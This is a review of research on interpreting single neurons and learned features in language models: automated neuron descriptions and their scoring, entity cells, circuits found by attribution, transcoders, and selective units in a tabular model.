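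Bills et al. (2023) also searched for directions that are easier to describe than neurons. Starting from a random direction, they alternated between writing a description and adjusting the direction so that its activations better matched the simulator's predictions. In layer 10, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. But the search selects directions for being easy to describe, so a high score does not show that GPT-2 uses them.

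### Why a high score can mislead

Neurons are inactive on most text, so a random sample of excerpts may contain no activation to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore scored each description on five top-activating and five random excerpts. This sample leaves out nearly all excerpts with intermediate activation.

Suppose a neuron is active on 200 of 10,000 excerpts. Its activation is 10 on 20 excerpts about Canadian ice hockey and 4 on 180 about other Canadian subjects, so the top five excerpts are all about hockey. Another 200 excerpts are about Mexico and do not activate the neuron. There is an 82% chance that none of the five random excerpts is about either country. The table compares three descriptions of the neuron, assuming that the simulator predicts one fixed value for every excerpt that fits a description and zero for the rest.

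| Description | Score on the ten excerpts | Correlation over all 10,000 | Fitting excerpts that activate the neuron | Activating excerpts that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice hockey | 1.00 | 0.64 | 100% | 10% |
| Canada | 1.00 | 0.93 | 100% | 100% |
| Canada and Mexico | 1.00 | 0.65 | 50% | 100% |

All three descriptions get a perfect score on the test. The hockey description misses nine tenths of the excerpts that activate the neuron, and the description that includes Mexico is wrong for half of the excerpts it covers.

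In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons that respond to the names of particular kinds of athlete, such as hockey players. They computed each neuron's average activation on every token in the vocabulary. Most responded to a sport in general, but the hockey neuron appeared to respond to Canada.

### Testing the best descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues checked 300 descriptions chosen at random from those that scored at least 0.8. For each description, they had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fit it and write sentences containing them. They also searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron and checked whether these fit the description.

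On average, 64% of the strings that fit a description activated its neuron, and 50% of the strings that activated a neuron fit its description. A score combining these two measures was 0.56 for the real pairs and zero when descriptions were paired with random neurons, so the descriptions contain information about their neurons. But among these 300, a higher score from GPT-4 did not mean a more accurate description. One neuron labeled "days of the week" responded to Wednesday but not Thursday, and also to part of a sentence about Philadelphia.

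Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as a response. A neuron that responds strongly to what its label describes and weakly to many other things would therefore score poorly, even though the label describes its strong responses well. This standard is too strict for some purposes, but it is the right one for testing the claim that a neuron represents only one thing.

They also tested whether groups of neurons did better than single neurons. A trained combination of 16 neurons with similar descriptions reached a combined score of 0.73, but 16 random neurons reached 0.69. Neurons whose descriptions do not mention these concepts evidently contain much of the information about them.

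Some descriptions were too vague to test precisely. One read "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves unclear whether the neuron should respond to a question mark. More than 30% of all descriptions contained the phrase "related to".

Huang and colleagues then tested whether GPT-2 uses the neurons as their labels suggest. GPT-2 completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. If a neuron encodes the year, replacing its activation on "The year after 2023 is" with its activation on the first sentence should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. Other tasks involved changing a verb's tense, converting units and naming a country's capital.

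For each task, Huang and colleagues replaced the activations of a growing share of neurons, starting with those whose descriptions best fit the concept. On most tasks this changed GPT-2's answers no more than replacing random neurons did. Descriptions that mention numbers did better than chance, but selecting neurons directly by how well their activity tracked the concept was far more effective. In the first layer, the best-matching 20% of neurons (1,280 neurons) produced 80% of the effect. They found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer in the expected way.

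This second test requires more of the descriptions than Bills and colleagues had claimed for them. OpenAI had pointed out that a description covers only the text that activates a neuron. A neuron that responds to periods might prepare GPT-2 to write a capital letter, or it might help count sentences. Still, the result rules out using the descriptions to choose which neurons to edit.

### Starting from the feature

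Researchers can also start with a feature and look for neurons that respond to it. Gurnee and colleagues did this in 2023 with sparse probing. They trained a classifier to detect a feature, such as French text, from the activations of at most *k* neurons. When *k* is 1, the method finds the most informative neuron. They searched for more than 100 features in seven language models, the largest with about 100 times as many parameters as the smallest.

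In the early layers, many neurons responded to a large number of unrelated phrases. One was active for "prime factors" and many other word pairs, but across 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 examples that activated it most were German words beginning with "Schönhe". A researcher who read only those examples would have concluded that it detected a German word. The models could still identify phrases by combining such neurons. Three of them each responded to "social security" and to other things, but the sum of their activations distinguished the phrase almost perfectly from everything else. This was direct evidence of superposition in a working language model.

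The middle layers contained neurons that seemed to have one meaning. One was active on French text, and another on the word "return" only in Go code. Setting the French neuron to zero raised the smallest model's error on French text by an average of 8% and hardly affected other languages. In the largest model, deleting one French neuron raised the error by only 0.2%. Neurons with the same label can therefore matter much more in one model than in another.

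Gurnee and colleagues did not claim to have proved that these neurons have only one meaning. The French neuron also responds to French names in other languages, and any sample could miss a rare second meaning. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with a score above 0.95, but less than half of its activations were on titles and the rest were on section headings. Tokens outside titles far outnumbered those inside, so the headings barely affected the averages.

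### Neurons that recur in separate models

If a neuron's role is not an accident of one training run, a similar neuron should appear when researchers train the same network again. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2 trained from different random starting weights. For each neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in each other copy whose activations correlated with it most strongly over 100 million tokens. They subtracted the highest correlation they got after randomly mixing the other copy's neurons, and called a neuron universal if the difference, averaged over the other copies, was above 0.5.

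In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed the threshold, compared with 4.2% in the small one. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary, but the small share agrees with de Varda and colleagues' finding that language models' own units match only slightly better than random mixtures.

The universal neurons usually had clear interpretations. Many responded to one word, and 18 of the 26 letters had a neuron that responded to the letter and, less strongly, to words beginning with it. Others responded to medical text, to places in Japan, or to any token that follows a comma. The universal neurons were inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, as one would expect of neurons dedicated to one feature each.

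Some neurons had effects that their inputs would not suggest. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons late in the network that lower the probability of a particular set of tokens, such as years. The neurons that suppress years are most active when the next token is likely to be a year. The researchers suggest that such neurons keep the model from being too certain. A description based on activating text would correctly connect the neuron with years, but a reader would probably expect it to make years more likely.

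When the team fixed another neuron in the medium-sized GPT-2 at high values, the ranking of the correct token hardly changed, but the model became less confident overall. The text that activates a neuron would not reveal a role like this.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed universal neurons through training. They appeared early, over 80% of them were still universal at later stages, and deleting them significantly raised the model's error. Universal neurons tend to have unusually large weights, so whatever they represent, deleting them should raise the error more than deleting typical neurons.

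### Better descriptions and better tests

Liu and colleagues noted in January 2026 that most methods still gave each neuron a single description. Their method, NeuronScope, uses a language model to list everything that a neuron's top-activating texts might have in common. It then breaks this list into single conditions, groups similar conditions into separate meanings, and rewrites each description several times based on its score. Neurons had about five meanings on average in Llama 3.1 8B, and between two and three in two smaller models.

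Rewriting raised scores by roughly 0.05 to 0.1, to between 0.39 and 0.66 depending on the model and layer. These scores are not comparable with OpenAI's, because Liu and colleagues score each description only on text that fits the meaning it describes. They also start from the strongest activations, so they can still miss a meaning that appears only in weak ones.

Other systems run new experiments. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, which has a language model generate or edit pictures, record how a unit in an image network responds, and plan further tests. For artificial units whose true role was known, human judges clearly preferred its descriptions to those of an earlier one-step method and slightly preferred them to descriptions by people. Another method has a model write new text that fits a description and measures how much the unit's activation rises. It also works on brain scans, with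 a small brain region in place of the unit. Descriptions of brain regions scored much lower than descriptions of features in BERT's early layers and about the same as those in its middle layers.

Scoring has changed as well, partly because sparse autoencoders produce millions of features to label. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) introduced five scores that take less compute. One of them rates how well a description predicts the effect of changing the feature, and it could explain features that the other scores missed. EleutherAI, a research group, warns that random counterexamples are a weak test of whether a description is too broad, as in the "Canada and Mexico" case. The test gets weaker as features become more specific. For image models, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) compares descriptions using crowdsourced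 ratings and allows for rater error.

Public catalogs still contain many older labels. In May 2026, Neuronpedia's description of neuron 1950 in the first layer of GPT-2 small was a failed answer from GPT-4: "There is not enough information provided to determine the behavior of neuron 4".

### Translating activity into text

A neuron's label is supposed to hold for every input. Newer tools instead translate a model's activity on one particular input, without first assigning a meaning to each unit. In December 2025, Anthropic presented Activation Oracles, language models trained to answer questions about their own activations in ordinary words. Anthropic's 2026 publications include *Natural Language Autoencoders*, on turning the internal activity of its model Claude into text.

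The tool avoids the problem of units with several meanings because it can draw on the whole pattern of activity, but its translations still need testing. Suppose a model is processing a customer's complaint and the tool reports that it is "considering a refund". The report may describe what the activations contain, or it may be a plausible guess from the topic. To find out, a researcher could change the relevant activity and check whether both the report and the model's behavior change, much as Huang and colleagues did with single neurons.

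## Entity cells in a language model

Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single GPT-2 neuron changed the answer in the way the neuron's description predicted. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) report single neurons that do have such effects in a newer language model, Qwen2.5-7B, in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. They named these neurons entity cells, after the grandmother cell, because each seems to give the model access to what it knows about one person, place or film.

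### How a neuron reads and writes

A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and passes it from layer to layer. Most of a layer's neurons are in its multilayer perceptron (MLP), and each has a fixed detector vector and a fixed output vector. The neuron compares its detector vector with the stream to get its activation, then multiplies its output vector by that activation and adds the result to the stream.

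Suppose the residual stream at the word "Obama" is (2, 1) and a neuron's detector is (3, 1). The neuron's activation is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. If its output vector is (0.5, −1), the neuron adds (3.5, −7) to the stream, and later layers receive (5.5, −6).

In Qwen and Llama models, each neuron actually takes two such readings, passes one through an activation function and multiplies the results. The product is the neuron's activation, and it can be negative, in which case the neuron writes a negative multiple of its output vector.

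A neuron adds the same vector whatever the input, and only the amount varies. It therefore cannot store Obama's birthplace, party and wife's name as separate facts. At most, its output can lead later layers to those facts, which is why Yona and colleagues call entity cells "access points".

### One neuron for each of 200 entities

They took 200 popular entities from PopQA, a collection of factual questions: 48 people, 82 places, six organizations and 64 other things, many of them films. For each entity they wrote prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every neuron at the last token of the name. Some neurons are always more active than others, so they also ran 399 general prompts and expressed each activation as *z*, the number of standard deviations above the neuron's average on those prompts. The stability score of a neuron is

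S = (mean of *z*)² / (standard deviation of *z*)

with both taken over the prompts about one entity. The neuron with the highest score, out of about 530,000, became the candidate cell for that entity.

The score is higher for neurons that respond strongly and consistently, but with few prompts, consistency can count for too much. Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity. Suppose neuron A has *z* values of 12 and 14 on the two prompts. Its mean is 13 and its standard deviation is 1, so it scores 169. Neuron B, with values of 3.00 and 3.02, scores about 906, although it responds much less strongly. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that using two prompts can make the choice of neuron unstable.

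The score also doesn't compare a neuron's responses to different entities, so a neuron that responded equally to every famous name could score highest for any of them. Evidence of selectivity therefore has to come from the later tests.

Of the 200 chosen neurons, 198 were in layers 0 to 5 of the model's 28. The other two, in layers 22 and 27, were for "Power" and "Saw", titles that are also everyday words. Yona and colleagues point out that the ranking was not limited to early layers, but the score probably favors them. The prompts for one entity differ only in the words before the name, and information from those words reaches the name gradually, layer by layer. A neuron in layer 1 therefore receives nearly the same input from each prompt, while a neuron in layer 20 may not. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same procedure picked neurons from a wider and deeper range of layers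 in four models from other families.

### Suppressing the cell

To test whether the model needs a candidate cell to recall facts about an entity, Yona and colleagues multiplied the cell's activation by factors from 1 down to −3 and measured recall. Their measure is 1 for normal recall, and its other reference point is the model's performance when an unfamiliar name replaces the entity's.

For Barack Obama, the candidate was neuron 10,941 in layer 2. When its activation was multiplied by −3, recall of facts about Obama fell to 0.123, while recall of facts about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. The questions about Trump are a control, like Portnoy's father and the blintzes in Lettvin's story. They also show that the neuron is selective, since multiplying the activation of a silent neuron changes nothing.

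For 131 of the 200 entities, suppressing the matching neuron substantially damaged the model's recall of that entity without disrupting the model in general.

Yona and colleagues describe this as evidence that the cells are necessary, but their intervention is much stronger than deletion. If a neuron's activation is 10, deletion changes it to 0, while multiplying it by −3 changes it to −30. That change is four times as large, and it reverses the neuron's usual output. The model might work well without that output and still fail when it is reversed.

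Pushing the Obama cell to −30 could also insert a signal for something else at Obama's name. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) shows that in this kind of network, a neuron's strong positive and strong negative activations occur on nearly unrelated input patterns, and it treats the two signs as separate features. Repeating the measurement that gave the count of 131 with a factor of zero would separate these possibilities, as would flipping other neurons that are just as active for the same name.

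### Driving the cell

The second test asks whether a cell is enough to bring an entity to mind. Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the layer's activations at X to their average over many entities. The model then had the impression of some entity, but no particular one. Finally, they set the candidate cell to

*m* + α(*v* − *m*)

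where *m* is the cell's average over entities, *v* is its value for the entity in question, and α is a strength. If *m* is 0.5 and *v* is 8, a strength of 1 gives 8, the cell's normal value for that entity, and a strength of 4 gives 30.5.

They ran this only on the 131 entities whose cells had passed the suppression test, with two questions per entity. Of these 262 questions, they used only the 109 for which the model, given the real name, had the start of a correct answer among its five most likely next tokens. They judged answers under driving by the same rule.

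| What Yona and colleagues wrote at X | Correct out of 109 |
|---|---|
| The average entity only | 1.8% |
| The average entity and another entity's cell | 1.8% |
| The average entity and the matching cell | 63.3% |

Of the 79 entities in this set, 41 passed with one neuron, and allowing up to five neurons raised the total only to 42.

The 63.3% success rate is inflated because Yona and colleagues tried nine strengths, from 1 to 200, and reported the best one for each entity. But if each try succeeded by chance 1.8% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of nine would succeed only about 15% of the time. Most of the effect is therefore real, though it may require activations that ordinary text never produces. At a strength of 200, the cell in the example above would reach about 1,500, against a normal value of 8.

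It is less clear what information the cell activates. Yona and colleagues note that scores based on an answer's first token can reflect priming. A cell that made "Michelle" more likely in any sentence would help the model answer a question about Obama's spouse but not one about his birthplace. Priming therefore explains less of the result when a cell helps with more kinds of question, but the experiment covers only a narrow range of relations.

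They also applied a different standard to all 131 entities, requiring the driven cell to restore at least 30% of the answer's usual probability and to beat both controls by a margin. Of these, 74 passed with a single neuron. So 37% of the original 200 entities have one neuron that passed both tests, and these are all popular entities. Yona and colleagues report that coverage is higher for popular entities.

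### Names, spellings and neighbors

An apparent entity cell might only detect a string of letters, just as the Jennifer Aniston cell might have been a cell for blonde actresses. This is a serious possibility in early layers. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024), which studied models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters, found that many active neurons in the early part of the network detect particular tokens or short token sequences.

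Yona and colleagues therefore repeated the search with altered names. Most misspellings and rephrasings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron. "FBI" and the agency's full name led to one neuron, and "Paris" written in several scripts led to another. A neuron that detected only one string would not respond to these variants. But the checks involve only three entities, all very famous, and a neuron could respond to several strings for the same thing without representing anything more abstract.

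In the map of all 200 cells, three pairs of related entities share a neuron: Japan and the Empire of Japan, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy and Helen of Troy. This recalls the human neuron that fired for both Luke Skywalker and Yoda. However, the names in each pair also end in the same word, and the search used only the last token of each name. The neuron for Helen of Troy may just be the neuron for "Troy", since it passed the suppression test for Troy but failed it for Helen.

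The last word does not determine everything, because Mexico and New Mexico have different neurons in different layers.

Sharing a top neuron is also a narrow measure of overlap, because a cell could respond to a hundred other entities without being the highest-scoring neuron for any of them. Waydo and colleagues estimated how many things a human cell responds to by counting its responses to everything shown on the screen. Doing the same for entity cells would require testing each one on thousands of names, which is easy in a language model.

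### Other models

The same procedure gave weaker results in the other six models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained further to follow instructions, has the same top neuron as the original for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 cells passed the suppression test. This shows that the cells persist through further training, but it is not an independent replication because the two models share most of their training.

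The table compares the original model with four from other families. The driving test here allowed up to five neurons per entity.

| Model | Passed suppression, out of 200 | Also passed driving | Share of all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 | 37.5% |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 11.5% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 2.5% |

In these four models, an altered name led to exactly the same neuron in only 30% to 50% of attempts. In OLMo, suppressing a cell also reduced recall for the control entity. Qwen3-8B was in between. Its cells were mostly in early layers, but the test on Obama and Trump was noisy, so Yona and colleagues used London and Paris instead to show the effect.

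They suggest that the difference may come from the training data, which would make entity cells a property of particular models. It could also come from the search method, since a procedure that picks one neuron will miss an entity that a model represents with five moderately active ones.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, give another reason to expect weak effects from a single neuron. They asked which layers have to process a name before the model can use a fact about the entity it refers to. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German", they let a few layers process Merkel's name and gave the other layers activations from the same sentence about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need those other layers to process Merkel's name.

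They did this for 2,000 facts in each of two models. On average, the name needed no further processing after about layer 5 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8 in Qwen3 8B, which agrees with the early position of entity cells. But one layer was rarely enough, and the typical route used about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen, often skipping others in between.

For about 80% of the facts, the search also found a second sufficient set of layers, usually a longer one that ended deeper in the network. A model with such a backup could recover from losing an early neuron. Hochman and colleagues do not know whether models use these backups without intervention, so the backups may or may not explain why so few cells passed in Llama.

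The findings are compatible if the cell only identifies the entity. In the driving test, Yona and colleagues had already written an average entity at the placeholder and left all the later layers intact. One neuron could then identify the entity while several layers retrieved the fact.

### How attribution finds neurons

Yona and colleagues started from an entity and looked for its neuron. Researchers can also start from a behavior and look for its circuit, meaning all the neurons that produce it. Arora, Wu and colleagues did this for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). They gave the model pairs of phrases such as "The parents" and "The parent" and measured how strongly it preferred "are" to "is".

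Removing each of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons in turn would be slow, so they estimated each neuron's effect with attribution. The score is

(activation on "The parents" − activation on "The parent") × gradient

where the gradient is how fast the preference for "are" changes as the neuron's activation rises. If a neuron is at 4 on the plural phrase and 1 on the singular one, and the gradient is 0.5, its score is 1.5. A neuron scores highly only if it distinguishes the two phrases and the output depends on it. The sentiment neuron might have passed the first condition and failed the second.

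The gradient describes the effect of tiny changes only, and larger changes may have a different effect. One remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient at several points between the two activations. Arora and colleagues got better results with RelP, which replaces the network's nonlinear steps with linear approximations that fit the current input. RelP needs one backward pass, while their version of integrated gradients needs ten.

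They then tested the highest-scoring neurons on new phrases in two ways. First they fixed all the other neurons at their averages and measured how much of the preference survived. Then they fixed the chosen neurons at their averages instead and measured how much remained. Suppose the model prefers "are" by 6 points when intact and by 0 when every neuron is fixed at its average. If the preference is 5.4 points in the first test and 0.6 in the second, the circuit has a faithfulness of 0.9 and leaves 0.1 unexplained. The second test guards against duplicates, because much of the preference would remain if other neurons could do the same job as the chosen ones.

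About 100 neurons were enough to control agreement, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests. These totals count a neuron once for each token at which it acts.

### Neurons and learned features as parts of a circuit

Most earlier researchers had expected single neurons to work badly as units of circuits, and had built circuits from sparse autoencoder features instead. Arora and colleagues attribute part of that expectation to how earlier comparisons defined a neuron. Those comparisons used the MLP's outputs to the residual stream, which, like the stream itself, have no privileged basis. When the team used the activations inside the MLP, which do have one, the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

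Autoencoder features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons with integrated gradients, but the circuits were about equal in size with RelP. Neurons also have the advantage of being the model's own parts, while an autoencoder always leaves some activity unexplained.

Circuits of equal size may not be equally easy to interpret. Attribution selects neurons by their effect on one choice between two verb forms. A neuron in the agreement circuit might respond to plural nouns, lists and French, but the test would not reveal this because its phrases contain no lists or French. The result therefore shows that few neurons matter for this task, but not what each one represents.

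Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), who think the comparison with biological neurons has misled the field, used sparse autoencoders to study the same grammar in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*. They found features in the small model Pythia-70M for a plural noun, a plural subject and the instruction to produce a plural verb. Removing these features from a plural subject made the model write "is" instead of "are", and inserting them into a singular subject had the opposite effect. The matching features for singular nouns worked less well. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the unmarked default, which a list of 200 influential neurons would not show by itself. They got similar results in two larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B.

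They also found that only some of the model's features that mark plural nouns affect the verb. So a learned feature, like a single neuron, can track a property without having the effect its label suggests.

### The neuron that says a capital

Arora and colleagues did try to interpret neurons in a second task. They asked an instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. To answer "Austin", the model has to work out that Dallas is in Texas. They used attribution to select 257 neurons, picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions were especially meaningful, and sorted these into six groups with names such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

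They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's most likely answer in a way that fitted the group's name. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model output the capitals of other states.

The group names fit some neurons better than others. According to their descriptions, one of the two neurons in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group to words that end in "un". The team chose the 23 neurons, about 9% of the circuit, for their readable descriptions. They say that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

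The best evidence for a single neuron comes from the "say a capital" group. Neuron 8,079 in layer 23 had the description "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". Arora and colleagues scaled its activation between zero and twice its normal value on 50 similar questions. On most of them, scaling this one neuron could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

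The neuron's description mentions only the text that activates it. The steering experiment showed its role in choosing a capital over a state. The neuron is not an entity cell, because it works for many states. It represents a step in the reasoning. In the same model, only five of 200 entities had a cell that passed both of Yona's tests.

### Learned features that copy neurons

Other researchers use transcoders to find circuits. A transcoder is closely related to a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, using many features of which only a few are active at a time. In principle, it could find features that no single neuron represents. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 published transcoders and found that many of their features closely match single neurons. They called a feature a neuron feature if its detector and output vector both pointed in nearly the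 same direction as those of one neuron.

Neuron features were a minority of each transcoder's features and were rare in early layers, but in the later layers of many models they accounted for more than half of all feature activity. They were also more reproducible, making up most of the features shared by two transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose found that only about 30% of an autoencoder's features recur in a second run. At least for transcoders, many of the features that do recur match individual neurons already in the network.

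Neurons did worse than transcoder features in some comparisons. On their strongest activations they were about as easy to interpret, but over a wider range of activations they were clearly harder, so top-activating examples can still make a neuron look easier to interpret than it is. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the team took the best-matching feature or neuron and looked at the text that activated it most. The phrase appeared in that text 75.6% of the time for transcoder features and almost never for neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three neurons that each had several meanings, whereas the transcoder had a feature for red.

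Shabalin and Piotrowski also reexamined two abilities that other researchers had located. One was addition, which Feucht and colleagues had traced to 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Only the transcoder features that matched these neurons had strong effects on addition, and removing those features lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

The other ability was keeping track of the position in a line of text, as one of Karpathy's cells did in 2015. In Gemma 3 4B, seven of eight features that peak at a particular position followed the tuning curve of a single neuron. Like the face cells of Chang and Tsao, these neurons are better described by a curve or an axis than by a concept. Each gives part of a measurement, so the model needs several to determine the position.

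### Important neurons without a concept

A neuron can greatly affect a model's behavior without representing anything in particular. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) describes a search for critical neurons, where altering a handful can cripple a model's language abilities. In a model with 70 billion parameters, the search found three such neurons when it started from a passage about polar bears, and three when it started from one about the Great Wall of China. The model's general language abilities depend on these neurons, so their influence is not evidence that they represent either topic.

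Some neurons are hard to describe by what activates them. *Darkness Visible* (2026) lists seven neurons in a language model that are each active on 79% to 91% of 512,000 tokens. One responds to words that continue a clause, such as "and" and "but", and is inactive at clause boundaries. The top-activating examples reveal little about such a neuron, and the tokens on which it is inactive are more informative.

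### Grandmother cells in a model of tables

Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, looked for selective units in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. They gave it records of emergency patients and had it predict, for example, who would need intensive care. They used the patients' diagnostic codes as concepts.

For each code, they ranked all 2,304 units by the mutual information between the unit's activation and the code. A unit's surprisal for a code is −log(*p*), where *p* is the share of units that rank at least as high. The top unit has a *p* of 1/2,304 and a surprisal of 7.74. A unit's selectivity for a code is its surprisal for that code divided by the sum of its surprisals for all codes, so a unit that stood out for only one code would score close to 1.

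The highest selectivity was 0.73, for a unit linked to congenital malformations. For each of the four prediction tasks, they picked the unit with the best combination of surprisal and selectivity, and the result was statistically significant in two. They concluded that some units were moderately selective but none were grandmother cells. The measure depends on the list of codes, because a shorter list tends to give higher values. They only recorded from the units, so the study does not show whether TabPFN uses any of them.

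They also recorded the values passed between layers, not the activations inside each MLP. If the result of Arora and colleagues carries over to tables, the values between layers are the less promising place to look.

*ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026), a follow-up with a newer version of TabPFN, used stricter statistics, comparing each unit's scores with those obtained after shuffling the patients' codes. It reports that fewer than 1% of units were significantly informative about a code and selective for it. The best units were linked to codes for depression, heart disease and cancer, among others, but no longer to congenital malformations or transport accidents, which had accounted for all four of the best units in the earlier study. The model, the selection of codes and the statistics had all changed, so it is impossible to say which change removed them.
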